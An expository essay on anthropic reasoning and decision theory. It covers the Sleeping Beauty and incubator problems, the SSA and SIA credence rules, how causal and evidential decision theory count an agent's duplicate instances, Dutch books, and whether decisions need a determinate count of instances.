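# Whether an agent's decisions need a determinate count of its own instances

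## What it means to count an agent's instances, and why a decision might depend on it

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions based on its beliefs and preferences, and an instance of the agent is one physical run of the procedure it uses to choose. A human normally has one instance, while a computer program can have thousands. Philosophers have also worked for decades on imagined cases in which a person has several instances, either because she wakes more than once with no memory of the other times or because a machine makes exact duplicates of her.

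Suppose a program controls a mechanical arm, which it can use to bet on a coin toss by buying a ticket. The program runs on ordinary wires if the coin landed heads and on thick wires if it landed tails. Cutting the thick wires lengthwise would leave two complete circuits, each able to run the program without the other, but nobody cuts them. It is hard to say whether the thick wires run one instance of the program or two, and there may be no fact that settles it. The program must still decide whether to buy the ticket, and the question is whether it needs to know the number of instances to choose well.

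There are reasons to think that the decision depends on the number of instances. One well-known rule of belief gives a possible world more weight the more instances it contains, so the number would affect how likely the program should think tails is. Duplicates that reason alike also act alike, so one decision to buy can lead to two purchases. The payoff may also go to several individuals or only one. However, there is only one arm and one ticket in this case, which is a reason to think the number doesn't matter.

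### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

Most of the literature begins from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga made widely known in a 2000 article. On Sunday, researchers explain the experiment to Beauty, put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whatever the result. They wake her again on Tuesday only if the coin landed tails, after giving her a drug that erases her memory of Monday. Beauty cannot tell one awakening from the other. Elga asked how strongly she should believe, on waking, that the coin landed heads. Each awakening is a separate run of the same reasoning from the same starting point, so there is one instance if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails.

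The incubator variant comes from the chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* in Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a coin and creates two people on heads or one on tails, each alone in a dark room. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, has the machine create two people on tails instead, which is more convenient because it matches Sleeping Beauty. The incubator has no equivalent of Sleeping Beauty's Sunday, because nobody exists beforehand who could hold an opinion about the coin or make a plan for the people to come.

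In *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers*, the mathematician Barlow (2024) separates three set-ups: several duplicates at the same time, one observer whom the experimenters wake repeatedly, and a fresh duplicate on each day. He reports that philosophers disagree about whether the three have the same solution, and he leaves the matter open. He replaces the human observers with robots that have a fixed program and a removable memory for each day. This guarantees that two observers with the same information will make the same decision, which the human version only suggests.

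Beauty does not know what the world is like (how the coin fell) or where in the world she is (which day it is). A degree of belief about where one is in the world is called a self-locating credence. There are two competing rules for how these two uncertainties fit together.

The self-sampling assumption, or SSA, starts from the non-anthropic probability of each world, which is the probability an outsider would give it without using the fact that he exists in it. Beauty keeps those probabilities for every world that could contain her. Within a world, she treats herself as a random member of her reference class, the group of observers among whom she might be. Both worlds contain her, so the probability of heads stays 1/2. She splits the 1/2 for tails evenly between Monday and Tuesday, giving 1/4 to each. People who give this answer are called halfers.

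Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she treats herself as a random member of all the observers who might exist in any of the worlds. The three possible awakenings are Monday after heads, Monday after tails, and Tuesday after tails. Each has a non-anthropic probability of 1/2 of happening, so she believes equally in each and assigns heads a probability of 1/3. People who give this answer are called thirders.

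Elga reached 1/3 without appealing to random sampling. If Beauty learned that the coin fell tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday or Tuesday, so Monday-and-tails is as likely as Tuesday-and-tails. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because the researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could wait to toss it until that evening, and she should give heads 1/2 on a fair toss that hasn't happened yet. Monday-and-tails is therefore also as likely as Monday-and-heads. These are the only three possibilities, so each has a probability of 1/3.

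The place of the number in these rules is easiest to see in general form. Suppose that world *w* has non-anthropic probability *q(w)* and contains *n(w)* instances. Then SIA gives it the credence

*q(w) × n(w)*, divided by the sum of the same product over all worlds.

For heads this is (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2) = 1/3. The count multiplies the probability directly.

Under SSA, the number of awakenings affects Beauty's credence in heads only once she learns which awakening this is. Before then, her credence is 1/2 however many awakenings tails would bring. If tails brings *n* awakenings and she hears that this is the first, her credence in heads should be 1/2 divided by (1/2 + 1/(2*n*)), which is *n*/(*n* + 1). With two awakenings, that is 2/3. Many people find this hard to accept, since the coin may not have been tossed yet. So-called double halfers keep 1/2 before and after the news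 by changing the ordinary rule for updating on evidence.

A theorem in Barlow (2025), *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, connects the dispute more closely to the number of observers. Barlow sets out four principles, the first of which is a mild technical condition. Under the second, an observer who knows how many observers there are, and which places they occupy, regards herself as equally likely to be any of them. Under the third, an observer who has learned her own location should agree about the world with an outsider who has the same information. Under the fourth, she should keep the objective probabilities. No assignment of credences satisfies all four principles unless the number of observers is the same in every world that has any. Thirders drop the fourth principle and halfers drop the third, but neither would need to drop one if heads and tails led to the same number of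 awakenings.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The question remains open, and *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) describes the debate as continuing. The main disagreement is over what Beauty learns when she wakes. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to defend a credence of 1/2 in heads, arguing that she was certain to wake however the coin landed, so waking cannot change her credence. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) argues for 1/3 because "she wakes at least once" and "she is awake now" are different pieces of evidence. An outsider who knows only that she wakes at least once gives heads 1/2, but one who walks into the laboratory and happens to find her awake should lower that to 1/3.

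In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) makes the same point against halfers who follow David Lewis's reply to Elga and accept that Beauty's credence in heads should be 2/3 once she learns it is Monday. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings, however the coin fell. While dreaming, she has learned nothing about the toss, so her credence in heads is 1/2, and part of that 1/2 belongs to the possibility that it is Tuesday and the coin fell heads. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out that possibility, so her credence in heads must drop below 1/2. If she began with a credence of 1/4 in each combination of day and result, it drops to exactly 1/3. A halfer can object that Beauty does not dream in the original problem, but Ackermans considers this reply at length and rejects it.

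Thirders seem to be in the majority, though the evidence for that is disputed. Ackermans finds that most published positions are on their side, whereas Barlow, following a review by Peter Winkler, thinks thirders are underrepresented in print because people who consider a question settled write fewer papers about it. Both positions have difficulties. Barlow points out, for example, that thirder reasoning, with some plausible additions, leads to near-certainty that the universe is infinite without any astronomical observation.

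### From a credence to a choice

Armstrong turns the puzzle into a decision by adding the coupon bet. Each time Beauty wakes, she may buy a coupon at price *x*. The coupon pays £1 if the coin fell tails. She values money linearly, so a second pound is worth as much to her as the first. After tails she gets the offer twice, and because she reasons the same way both times, she buys two coupons or none. In the incubator, each person gets a separate offer.

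What Beauty should pay for a coupon depends on both her credence and whether her decision theory counts the other purchase. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by what it causes, holding the acts of other instances fixed. Beauty's purchase on Monday does not cause her purchase on Tuesday, so a follower of CDT ignores Tuesday's coupon. Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by what the agent should expect given that she does it. If Beauty buys now, she should expect that she also buys at any other awakening, so a follower of EDT counts that coupon too.

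One can evaluate a policy instead of a single act. A policy is a rule that assigns an act, or a probability for each act, to each observation. Beauty observes the same thing at every awakening, so her policy in the coupon bet is a probability of buying at any given price. A judgement is *ex ante* if it takes the standpoint before the situation begins and covers all the instances together. Beauty can make such a judgement on Sunday. In the incubator nobody is there to make it, and some philosophers doubt that a standpoint nobody occupies can bind the people who come later. On several theories, the agent nevertheless chooses from that standpoint and does not use self-locating credences.

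### How a count can fail

All of this assumes that each world contains a definite number of instances. A count is determinate when exactly one whole number is correct. That requires a criterion for what counts as running the decision procedure, a criterion for when two runs are distinct, and a physical system to which both apply without borderline cases. The Sleeping Beauty case meets these conditions. The coin fixes the number of instances, and although Beauty doesn't know that number, she can spread her belief over the possible values. In a harder case, an observer could know every physical fact about the system and still find that no number is the correct one.

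Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, distinguish two ways a count of subjects can fail to be a determinate whole number. It can be indeterminate, meaning neither determinately one nor determinately two, or intermediate, meaning an exact value between whole numbers, such as 1.34. Their argument uses a gradual series, taken from Luke Roelofs, in which two separate conscious brains are joined one neural connection at a time until there is a single unified mind. Either the number of subjects never changes, or there were never any subjects, or a single connection makes two subjects into one, or the change is gradual. Only some radical views can accept the first two options. The third makes an enormous difference depend on a tiny one, and a defender of whole numbers has to claim that this happens in every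 possible series like this.

The argument is about consciousness, and an instance of a decision procedure need not be conscious. It still applies to the extent that running a procedure also depends on physical organisation that comes in degrees, as it plainly does for connected or half-connected circuits. One could resist the argument by appealing to integrated information theory, a mathematical theory of consciousness that always yields a whole number, but the theory implies the sharp jumps that Schwitzgebel and Nelson find implausible. One could also hold that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. The count would then always be determinate but sometimes unknowable, and an agent could assign probabilities to it, as Beauty does to the result of the coin toss.

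### Bostrom's wires

The closest thing in the literature to a half-divided agent is a thought experiment about copper wire in Bostrom's *Quantity of experience* (2006). Bostrom first asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or share one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification, and argues for Duplication mainly from the views' consequences. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. In an infinite universe, where every possible brain state probably occurs somewhere already, nobody could cause any pain. Experience would also stop being evidence, because someone somewhere misreads any given instrument in any given way, and if identical experiences count only once, the rare misreadings are as numerous as the correct readings. These reasons for preferring one way of counting experiences will be less persuasive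 to a reader who cares about neither ethics nor evidence in infinite worlds.

He then asks when the second experience begins. In his example, a computer built of copper wire runs a conscious mind, and its engineers split the computer in four steps.

1. Signals pass along the wire as the program runs.
2. The engineers imagine a plane along the axis of the wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. They slide a thin sheet of insulation into that plane.
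4. They cut through the insulation and move the two halves far apart.

An imaginary plane changes nothing, and distance makes no difference to circuits that already work independently, so duplication has to come at step 3, when the insulation goes in. The insulation removes a dependence between the halves. Before it goes in, a blockage in the upper half would send current across the plane into the lower half, but afterwards each half would keep computing from its own inputs, whatever happened to the other. An uncut wire therefore makes one computer on Bostrom's criterion, however thick it is.

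The count becomes doubtful during step 3. If the engineers insulate the machine one component at a time, larger and larger stretches of the computation and the corresponding experience exist twice. Each stretch still exists either once or twice, so Bostrom sees no special difficulty in this case. He finds the count harder to settle when a leaky sheet runs through the whole machine and lets each signal across with some probability *P*. At *P* = 1 there is one computer, and at *P* = 0 there are two. He argues that it would be arbitrary to pick a value in between at which the second mind suddenly appears. His preferred conclusion is that the quantity of experience can be a fraction, and he asks in passing whether some such machine might have 1.78 experiences of the same kind. He also allows that it may instead be indeterminate whether the computation happens once or twice, and suggests that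 fractions could then make the concept of mind precise enough for such cases.

### The thick-circuit case, and three numbers to keep apart

The example of the program with the mechanical arm is invented for illustration. A fair coin decides the agent's hardware. On heads, the agent runs on thin wires, and there is one instance. On tails, it runs on wires thick enough that cutting them lengthwise would give two working circuits. Nobody cuts them, both sides carry the same signals, and all the wiring leads to one arm. The arm receives one offer, to buy at price *x* a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and either buys it or refuses. The agent knows all this but cannot see which hardware it has.

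Someone who accepts Bostrom's criterion will say that the uncut circuit clearly holds one instance, while someone who counts complete sets of working parts may say it holds two. The count is open for anyone who has not settled on a criterion. Readers who accept Bostrom's criterion can imagine a leaky sheet inserted into the thick wires, which makes the count uncertain again without changing the arm or the coupon.

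The doubt directly affects an agent that follows SIA. If the thick circuit holds one instance, the agent's credence in heads should be 1/2. If it holds two, the credence should be 1/3. If the formula accepts fractions, 1.78 instances give a credence of about 0.36. If no number is correct, SIA has no input, and it is unclear what the agent should believe about an ordinary coin.

Before concluding that the agent cannot choose, we have to distinguish the number of its instances from two other numbers that usually match it. One is the number of outputs in the world that follow the agent's choice, here the number of coupons it buys if it decides to buy. The other is the number of individuals who receive the payoff. In the incubator, all three are equal. After tails, there are two people, two coupons and two winners, so it is easy to say "two" without specifying what is being counted. Simple changes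 to the setup make the numbers differ, as the table shows for the situation after tails.

| Case | Instances | Coupons that follow a decision to buy | Individuals who receive the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incubator; each person keeps his winnings | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sleeping Beauty | 2 | 2 | One woman, or two if her awakenings count as separate individuals |
| Two separate computers wired to one arm; their owner collects | 2 | 1 | 1 |
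| One computer wired to two arms; its owner collects | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Thick circuit; its owner collects | Open | 1 | 1 |

When two computers control one arm, a decision to buy yields only one coupon, though nobody doubts that there are two computers. When one computer controls two arms, the same decision yields two coupons. The number of coupons depends on how the computers are wired to the arms, so an engineer could work it out from a diagram without any theory of what makes two runs of a program distinct.

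The third number, the number of recipients, is less secure. If an owner collects the pound, there is one recipient however anyone counts the circuits. But if the reward were instead a pleasant experience for whoever runs on the wires, doubt about the number of instances would also be doubt about the number of recipients, though there would still be one coupon.

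## How the number of instances enters a bet, and how it can be counted twice

The number of awakenings can enter Beauty's coupon bet in two ways. Under SIA it raises her credence in tails, and under EDT it raises the number of coupons she expects to hold if the coin landed tails. If she relies on only one effect, she arrives at the price that is best for her over the whole experiment. She pays too much if she relies on both and too little if she relies on neither.

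### Four prices for the same coupon

Suppose Beauty wants as much total money as possible and doesn't care which day she earns it. She can follow CDT or EDT and form her credence by SSA or SIA, so there are four ways to calculate the highest price *x* she should pay for the £1 coupon.

A follower of CDT counts only the coupon in front of her. If she uses SSA, her credence in tails is 1/2 and her expected gain is 1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x*, or 1/2 − *x*, so she should buy at any price below 1/2. If she uses SIA, her credence in tails is 2/3 and her expected gain is 2/3 − *x*, so she should buy at any price below 2/3.

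A follower of EDT expects to buy two coupons if the coin fell tails. With SSA, she expects to gain 1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x*, or 1 − 3*x*/2, which is positive when *x* is below 2/3. With SIA, she expects to gain 2/3 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/3 × *x*, or 4/3 − 5*x*/3, which is positive when *x* is below 4/5.

| Decision theory | Credence in tails | Coupons she counts after tails | Weight of tails against heads | Highest price |
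|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1/2 (SSA) | 1 | 1 to 1 | 1/2 |
| CDT | 2/3 (SIA) | 1 | 2 to 1 | 2/3 |
| EDT | 1/2 (SSA) | 2 | 2 to 1 | 2/3 |
| EDT | 2/3 (SIA) | 2 | 4 to 1 | 4/5 |

On Sunday, Beauty can calculate the average value of buying at every awakening for a price of *x* pounds. Half the time the coin lands heads and she loses *x* once. Otherwise it lands tails and she gains 1 − *x* twice. The average is 1 − 3*x*/2, so the plan makes money on average at any price below 2/3 of a pound, or about 67p. A Beauty who combines EDT with SIA buys at 75p, although the plan loses 12.5p on average at that price. One who combines CDT with SSA refuses at 60p, although the plan would gain her 10p on average.

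Tails should get twice the weight of heads because it brings two coupons instead of one. Beauty can put that factor of two into her credence or into her count of coupons, and she gets the same price either way. If tails led to *n* awakenings, the best price would be *n*/(*n* + 1). If she left the number out, she would still get 1/2, and if she used it twice, she would get *n*²/(*n*² + 1). With ten awakenings, the three prices are about 91p, 50p and about 99p. Armstrong also reaches 2/3 in the original case, where *n* is 2, without using any self-locating credence.

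In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) illustrates both mistakes with one game. Beauty chooses Left or Right at each awakening. Left pays only if the coin landed heads, and in the first version it pays 3. Right pays 2 at each awakening, but only if the coin landed tails. A halfer who follows CDT expects 3/2 from Left and 1 from Right, so she chooses Left. She therefore earns 3/2 on average, when always choosing Right would have earned her 2.

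In the second version, which an anonymous reviewer suggested to Conitzer, Left pays 5. Always choosing Left is now worth 5/2 on average, and always choosing Right is still worth 2. But a thirder who follows EDT expects 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 from Left and 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3 from Right, so she chooses Right. Her sum for Right counts the number of tails awakenings twice, once in the credence of 2/3 and once as a factor of 2 multiplying the payoff of 2. She will keep choosing Right until Left pays more than 8, although Left is the better plan once it pays more than 4. The halfer who follows CDT switches to Left too early, once it pays more than 2. The thirder who follows CDT and the halfer who follows EDT both switch at 4, and Conitzer proves that a thirder who follows CDT chooses well in every game where each choice adds its own amount to the total.

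### The same mistake with ordinary evidence

In these games, tails brings more awakenings than heads, but double counting can also occur when every world has the same number of instances. The AI researcher Paul Christiano devised a bet of this kind, which DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, treats as one of the main objections to combining EDT with SIA or similar rules.

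An agent assigns a 50% probability to a mathematical statement X. It checks X on a calculator that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, at random, and the calculator shows "true". Someone then offers the agent a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false. The universe is so large that *N* copies of the agent face the same offer, each with its own calculator. The agent cares about the copies' total winnings, and all the copies who see "true" make the same decision.

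The bet is worth taking only for someone more than 99.9% sure of X, and a calculator that is 99% reliable doesn't seem to justify that much confidence. But an EDT agent that first updates on the display will accept the bet. It raises its credence in X to 99% and then asks how much money its decision brings in each case.

- If X is true, 0.99*N* copies see "true" and win $1 each, for a total of $0.99*N*.
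- If X is false, 0.01*N* copies see "true" by mistake and lose $1,000 each, for a total loss of $10*N*.

An agent that uses its updated probability of 99% expects 0.99 × $0.99*N* − 0.01 × $10*N*, a gain of about $0.88*N*. If it uses the prior probability of 50% instead, it expects 0.5 × $0.99*N* − 0.5 × $10*N*, a loss of about $4.5*N*. The calculation with the prior already accounts for the display, because it includes only the copies who see "true", and there are 99 times as many of those if X is true. An agent that has also updated on the display uses the ratio of 99 to 1 twice, so it bets as if the odds were 9,801 to 1, a probability of about 99.99%.

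Every term contains *N*, so *N* doesn't affect whether the bet looks good. The agent only needs to know that 99 times as many copies see "true" if X is true as if X is false. If every copy ran on wires thick enough to count as two instances, both totals would double and the ratio would stay at 99 to 1. This assumes that there are many copies. A solitary agent would calculate 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 and refuse, because it would have no other copies' winnings to add.

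The result also depends on which decisions the agent thinks are linked with its own. Suppose every copy bets on whatever its own calculator shows, and that they all accept or all refuse. If they accept, 99% of them win $1 and 1% lose $1,000, whether X is true or false. The agent then expects a loss of $9.01*N* and refuses, even though it has updated. The number of linked bets is now the same in both cases, so the evidence affects the calculation only through the agent's credence.

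In another of Conitzer's examples, linking more decisions has the opposite effect and leads a halfer who follows EDT into a mistake. A three-sided coin is equally likely to land heads, tails or on its edge. Beauty wakes once in a white room on heads, once in a black room on tails, and once in each room on the edge. The colours stand for any two kinds of awakening that she can tell apart. At each awakening she chooses Left, which pays 3 if the coin landed heads or tails, or Right, which pays 2 if it landed on its edge. Always choosing Left earns 2 on average, and always choosing Right earns 4/3.

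Suppose she wakes in the white room. She rules out tails and divides her credence evenly between heads and the edge. She would be in an exactly similar position in a black room, so if she chooses Right here, she should expect to choose Right there too. She therefore expects 3/2 from Left and 1/2 × 4 = 2 from Right, and chooses Right. The colour of the room has already halved the weight of the two results that bring a single awakening, and she then also counts both awakenings on the edge.

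Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, uses a similar case to construct bets that exploit any follower of EDT, whether halfer or thirder. The argument requires that Beauty's choice be evidence about what she would do with different but "symmetric" information. A follower of EDT could deny this and treat the white and black rooms as unrelated, but that is hard to defend when the rooms differ only in colour. Pairing EDT with SSA gives the right price for the coupon, but in general it is safe from such bets only if Beauty has the same information at each of her linked decisions.

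### When the extra instances buy nothing

In the coupon bet, the agent buys one coupon at each awakening, so the number of purchases equals the number of instances. The two numbers can differ in a lottery that came up in discussion of Christiano's bet. A ticket costs $10 and has a 1% chance of winning $100. The agent cares only about how much money a charity receives, and it can easily make up to 1,000 copies of itself in any state of mind it likes. If it doesn't buy a ticket, it gives the charity $10.

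The agent considers a plan called "buy and copy". It will buy the ticket, and if the ticket wins, it will make 1,000 copies that have exactly the observations it has now. There would then be 1,001 instances with these observations if the ticket wins and only one if it loses. Under SIA, the agent's credence in winning, given that it follows the plan, is

(0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 10.01 / 11 = 0.91.

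An agent that follows EDT therefore expects the charity to receive $91 if the agent adopts the plan and $10 if it doesn't buy the ticket, so it buys the ticket. An outside observer would expect the charity to receive $1.

The copies don't give the charity any money. The agent has only arranged for many more instances of itself to exist in the world where the ticket wins, and has become confident of winning as a result. It uses the number of instances only once, in its credence, but even that is a mistake. It should multiply by the number of donations that follow from its choice, which is one whether or not there are any copies.

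The thick-circuit case is a small version of the same problem. An agent that follows SIA will pay up to 2/3 for the coupon if it counts the thick wires as two instances, and up to 1/2 if it counts them as one. It has only one arm and buys only one coupon, so the best plan is to pay at most 1/2 however the instances are counted. An agent that uses EDT with SSA gets this right without counting the instances, because it multiplies only by the number of purchases. In Sleeping Beauty, putting the factor of two into the credence gives the same result as putting it into the number of coupons, but only because Beauty buys a coupon at every awakening.

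### Bets that guarantee a loss

Philosophers usually illustrate the loss from a bad price with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time although together they are certain to lose money. A diachronic Dutch book spreads the bets over time. The bookmaker must not know more than Beauty does, and he must offer her the same bet at all the awakenings she cannot tell apart, because otherwise she could work out the day from the offer.

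Christopher Hitchcock gave a Dutch book in 2004 against halfers who follow CDT. On Sunday, Beauty bets $15 on tails at even odds, and at each awakening she bets $10 on heads at even odds. Her credence in heads is always 1/2, so each bet looks fair to her, and the bookmaker can add a few cents to make it attractive. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it lands tails, she wins $15 but loses $10 twice, so she loses $5 either way.

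When she wakes, a thirder who follows CDT refuses the bet because she thinks heads is less likely than tails. A halfer who follows EDT also refuses, because she expects to lose the bet twice if the coin fell tails.

In 2010, Briggs published a Dutch book argument against thirders who follow EDT. DiGiovanni gives the stakes, which include a small amount ε that makes each bet attractive.

| | Heads | Tails |
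|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | wins $15 + 2ε | loses $15 − ε |
| Bet at each awakening | loses $20 − ε | wins $5 + ε |
| Total | loses $5 − 3ε | loses $5 − 3ε |

Sunday's bet has an expected gain of 3ε/2 for anyone who thinks the coin is fair. On waking, a thirder who follows EDT calculates an expected gain of 1/3 × (−20 + ε) + 2/3 × 2 × (5 + ε) = 5ε/3, so she accepts that bet too. Beauty would refuse the waking bet under any of the other three pairings of credence and decision theory.

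Both Dutch books exploit the prices in the first table. When Beauty bets $10 on heads at even odds, she is in effect selling, for $10, a coupon that pays $20 if the coin fell tails. She gets half its face value, when she should accept no less than two thirds. When she risks $20 to win $5 on tails, she is in effect paying $20 for a coupon that pays $25 if the coin fell tails. She pays four fifths of its face value, when she should pay no more than two thirds. In both cases the bets at her awakenings lose her $5 on average. Sunday's bet costs her nothing on average and serves only to spread the loss evenly, so that she loses $5 however the coin lands.

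Opinions differ on what these Dutch books prove. Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, argues that the standard Bayesian framework can represent the Sleeping Beauty problem and that the thirder, properly represented, is not vulnerable to a diachronic Dutch book. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* cites Joseph Halpern's result that thirders can fall for a Dutch book too, and argues that such a loss does not make Beauty irrational, at least if she is a halfer. Both sides can find examples partly because, as the table of prices shows, halfers and thirders are each safe from these two Dutch books with one decision theory and exposed with the other.

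### DiGiovanni's defence

DiGiovanni accepts that an agent who combines EDT with SIA will take these bets, but argues that this is no reason to give up either. He argues mainly against two assumptions, which he calls pragmatism about anthropics. The first is that a rule for self-locating credences is acceptable only if an agent who acts on it makes good decisions by some standard, such as avoiding Dutch books. The second is that there is no independent reason to hold such credences.

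DiGiovanni objects that this makes beliefs depend on the wrong things. Beauty's credence in tails is about how a coin landed, not how she should choose. If she gave up SIA because it works badly with EDT, she would have to take it up again if she were later persuaded of CDT, although she would have learned nothing new about the coin. Most people are not certain of either theory, and it is unclear what credence they should have. Beauty's credence would also depend on how selfish she was. In the calculator bet, for example, the agent counts the evidence twice only because it cares about its copies' winnings. DiGiovanni says he can think of no other subject where beliefs ought to follow values in this way.

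DiGiovanni also offers an argument for updating that doesn't mention bets. If "I" refers to a first-person perspective, and nothing indicates which observer in a world has it, then I should think I am equally likely to be any of them. If I was certain to exist in any world with suitable conditions, this leads to SSA with a wide reference class. If I was more likely to exist the more observers there were, it leads to SIA. One can reject this argument by holding that each person was bound to be the observer she is. DiGiovanni sees some merit in that view, and a critic in the comments complained that he gives no reason to prefer his own.

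The calculator bet supports him on this point. To avoid double counting, the agent could change what it believes by using SSA with the smallest possible reference class, under which an observer rules out only those worlds where nobody has her observations. In a very large universe, some copy sees "true" on its calculator whether or not X is true, so the agent can rule nothing out. It would have to give X a probability of 50% even after seeing "true" on a calculator that is 99% reliable. It seems better to believe X with 99% confidence and evaluate the bet another way, such as with the calculation that uses the prior.

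Conitzer gives another reason not to infer which credences are correct from how much money Beauty earns by acting on them. In his game *Three Awakenings*, there is no coin and Beauty always wakes three times. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it all three times. A follower of CDT who assumes that she does the same thing on both other days will press Right, because this adds $100 whether she presses Right on both of those days or on neither. She therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, when she would have received $200 for never pressing it.

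Conitzer then adds a coin toss that leads to this game 99% of the time. In the remaining 1%, Beauty gets $100 each time she presses Left. If she mixed up the two probabilities, she would press Left and earn more on average, but her belief about the coin would still be wrong. The example shows that someone can earn more money by acting on an incorrect credence. It doesn't directly defend EDT with SIA, because a follower of EDT would press Left in the original game anyway.

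DiGiovanni considers the Dutch book in two situations. In the first, Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, when she has no self-locating evidence yet. She can see that the two bets together are certain to lose, so she binds herself to refuse the bet offered at the awakenings. This is the best action available, so under EDT she chooses it, and she avoids the loss without changing how she forms beliefs.

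In the second situation, she can't bind herself. When she wakes, she has already made Sunday's bet, and refusing the new one won't undo it. She thinks tails is twice as likely as heads and expects to win the bet twice if she accepts. DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to choose as if it were still Sunday, when she gave both results equal weight, even though only one of them is real. He later noted a precedent in Brian Hedden's defence of "time-slice rationality". On such a view, an agent is rational if each of her choices is rational when she makes it, even if the choices together are certain to lose.

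He adds that agents who refuse to update can also choose badly. In one case, which he adapts from Joe Carlsmith, ten people close their eyes in a room. God picks one of them at random and tosses a fair coin. On heads, he puts a red jacket on that person, and on tails he puts one on everybody. He offers each person in a red jacket a bet that wins $(1 + *C*) on heads and loses $1 on tails. Before the toss, each person has a 1 in 20 chance of winning the bet and a 1 in 2 chance of losing it, so accepting is a good plan only if *C* is more than 9.

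Suppose *C* is 5. A person who sees her red jacket and doesn't update gives heads a probability of 1/2. If she counts only her own money, the bet seems to be worth 1/2 × $6 − 1/2 × $1 = $2.50, and she accepts. She would refuse if she counted the losses of all ten people on tails, since the bet would then be worth 1/2 × $6 − 1/2 × $10 = −$2. But she may not care about the other nine, or may doubt that they will choose as she does. A follower of SIA who counts only her own money gives tails a probability of 10/11 and correctly refuses.

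DiGiovanni concludes that *ex ante* results do not favour one updating rule in every case, even for agents who all follow EDT. That seems right, and it weakens the case for choosing SSA because of its betting record. It does less to justify an agent that counts its instances twice. In each of these examples, an agent could find the best plan without a rule for self-locating credences, by using the prior probabilities and adding up the gains and losses that would follow from each plan.

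Losses from counting twice can also build up over time. Suppose Beauty goes through the experiment every week, considers each week separately, and can buy coupons at 75p. If she combines EDT with SIA, she will keep buying and lose about 12.5p a week on average. DiGiovanni can reply that she should commit herself on one of the Sundays to not buying, which she can do. But in the incubator case nobody exists before the toss, so the people it creates can't commit in advance. On his view, each of them may be right to pay 75p for a coupon, even though they all want to maximise their combined money and a policy of buying loses money on average.

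One reader of the post objected by comparing the double count to mixing purple paint. You can add the red before or after the blue, but if you do both, the paint is no longer purple. On this analogy, SIA and EDT are two ways of allowing for the extra awakening, and an agent should use only one. DiGiovanni replied that they aren't two ways of doing the same task, because SIA is a view about what to believe and EDT is a view about how to choose. Another reader argued that agents who can modify themselves will mostly choose to stop updating, so hardly any agents would follow the supposedly correct rule. DiGiovanni answered that, unlike him, those agents were bound by their earlier selves.

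These replies are consistent, but they depend on rejecting the *ex ante* standard, and DiGiovanni admits that he can't show someone who accepts that standard to be wrong. The lottery with copies is harder for him because it involves a single choice rather than a sequence of bets, and an agent that follows EDT with SIA gives up a certain $10 for the charity in exchange for an average of $1. DiGiovanni agrees that creating copies in this way, to make good news more likely from the agent's own point of view, is very counterintuitive. But he thinks it is no worse than the standard counterexamples to EDT, which he is willing to accept. A reader who is not already committed to EDT has less reason to accept them.

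### Choosing how to update

DiGiovanni's argument treats beliefs and decisions separately. But an agent might be able to choose how to update her beliefs, in which case her decision theory could affect them even without bets. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz considers which updating rule Beauty should adopt on Sunday night if she wants her later credences to be accurate, meaning close to the truth. If the coin lands tails, the drug returns her mind on Tuesday to its Monday morning state, so the rule she adopts on Sunday fixes her beliefs on both mornings.

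The number of awakenings also matters when Beauty scores the accuracy of her credences. Ackermans explains that she can either add up the accuracy over the two mornings after tails or average it. If she adds, the three possible awakenings have equal weight, and the best credence in heads is 1/3. If she averages, as Schwarz, a halfer, does, the two mornings after tails together have the same weight as the one morning after heads, and the best credence is 1/2.

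His post discusses Kenny Easwaran's question to him about what Beauty's credence in heads should be on Wednesday, when the experiment is over. The natural answer is 1/2. But suppose that before her last night of sleep she gives 1/2 to heads, 1/4 to tails and Monday, and 1/4 to tails and Tuesday. If it is Monday after tails, the drug will erase her present state of mind, and no later self will inherit it. So when she wakes on Wednesday, she seems able to rule out that possibility, which raises her credence in heads to (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3.

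Schwarz tests this result with two bets. Both cost $*x* and pay $1 on heads, and the agent has the same three credences. In the first bet, she gets her money back if it is Monday after tails. Her expected gain is 1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/4 × *x*, so she should pay up to $2/3. In the second bet, if it is Monday after tails, she loses whatever a perfect twin paid for the same bet. Schwarz thinks the second bet is closer to Beauty's situation, because Beauty can be confident that she adopts the same rule on both days.

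A follower of EDT assumes that the twin pays *x* as well, so her expected gain is 1/2 − *x* and she should pay up to 1/2. A follower of CDT treats the twin's price as a fixed amount *y* and expects to gain 1/2 − 3*x*/4 − *y*/4. The most she should pay is then 1/3 if the twin paid $1 and 2/3 if the twin paid nothing. If both reason in the same way, the only stable price is 1/2.

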